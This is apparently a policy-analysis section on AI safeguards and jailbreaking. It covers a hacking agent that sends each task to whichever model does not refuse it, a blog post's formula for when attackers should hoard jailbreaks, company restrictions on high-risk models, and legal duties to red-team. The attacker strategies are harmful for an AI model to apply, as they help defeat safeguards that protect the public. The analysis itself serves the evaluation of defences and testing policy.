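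Attackers can also combine models. Seoul Shinmun describes ARTEX, a Chinese hacking agent linked to recent attacks on South Korean financial companies. It has no model of its own and uses GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and others. A tool like this could send each task to whichever model doesn't refuse it.

The company with the weakest safeguards doesn't determine the risk of every kind of harm, because its model may be less capable than the best one. Suppose the best model would raise an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, but only 5% of attackers can bypass its safeguards. A weaker model would add 4 points, and 80% of attackers can bypass its safeguards. On average, the best model adds 0.5 points per attacker and the weaker one adds 3.2. Halving the weaker model's bypass rate would remove 1.6 points, while making the best model impossible to jailbreak would remove only 0.5. For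 a task that only the best model can do, however, that model's safeguards matter most. Open-weight models shorten the time during which only the best model can do such a task.

### Would attackers save their best jailbreaks?

Public tests would make safeguards look stronger than they are if attackers were saving their best jailbreaks for later models. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an undated blog post, explains why they might. Using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to find and block it, while an attacker who waits may be able to use it on a more useful model.

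The post expresses the trade-off as:

expected value = 2^(−*d*/*h*) × (1 + *d*/*c*)

Here *d* is the delay in months, *h* is the jailbreak's half-life (the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working) and *c* is the time it takes capability to double. As the attacker waits, the first part falls and the second rises. The best delay is *h*/ln 2 − *c*, or zero if that is negative. The table uses the post's value of 4.3 months for *c*.

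| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | Same |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

The answer depends almost entirely on the half-life of jailbreaks, which nobody knows. The post cites an estimate that secret software flaws survive for a median of about five years. Jailbreaks probably don't last that long, because the leading developers replace their models and classifiers every few months, while old code can stay in use for years. GAO's investigators found that published jailbreaks failed on all four services they tried. A jailbreak that nobody has used or published should last longer, but it still has to work on a new model that its finder has never seen.

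The result also depends on how value grows. The post assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value. If each doubling instead doubled the value, an attacker should wait indefinitely if the half-life is longer than 4.3 months and never wait if it is shorter.

The calculation also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once. A careful group could keep one for years by using it occasionally against important targets, while a criminal who needs money now has little reason to wait. Hoarding jailbreaks therefore makes most sense for well-funded groups such as intelligence agencies. There is no public evidence that they do this, but there wouldn't be any if the hoarding were successful.

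Hoarding would distort some tests more than others. Bug bounties and reports of real attacks reveal only the jailbreaks that people are willing to give up. AISI's testers have no such reason to hold back, so their results are a better guide. The post also argues that many skilled people don't bother to jailbreak today's models because the models aren't yet useful enough to them. If stronger models attract these people, safeguards will face better attackers even if nobody has hoarded jailbreaks.

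### What companies do when safeguards lag

A company whose safeguards aren't ready can delay a model, remove abilities from the public version or release it anyway. Anthropic did the first two with its Mythos-class models. It restricted Mythos in April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public in June, once it judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release", according to its launch announcement. Anthropic still blocked most of Fable 5's work in biology and much of its work in cybersecurity.

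OpenAI also limited its strongest model. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same rating, only to vetted customers.

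Some of these decisions were made under government pressure. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to customers the administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and released the model more widely in July.

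Companies have been less willing to promise to pause development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic was still cautious enough to hold back Mythos two months later. But under the new policy, its commitment to pause could lapse just when several companies have equally dangerous models.

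### Is there a legal duty to test safeguards?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing, also called red-teaming. It doesn't specify how long a safeguard has to withstand an expert's attempts to bypass it.

In the United States, testing before release is officially voluntary. O'Brien reports that an executive order signed in June 2026 created a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The same month, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5, which showed that it could also act against a company that had already released its model.

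GAO's covert tests have increased pressure for a firmer rule. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. Mandatory tests could force the companies with the weakest safeguards to improve them, but would not catch jailbreaks that people discover after release.
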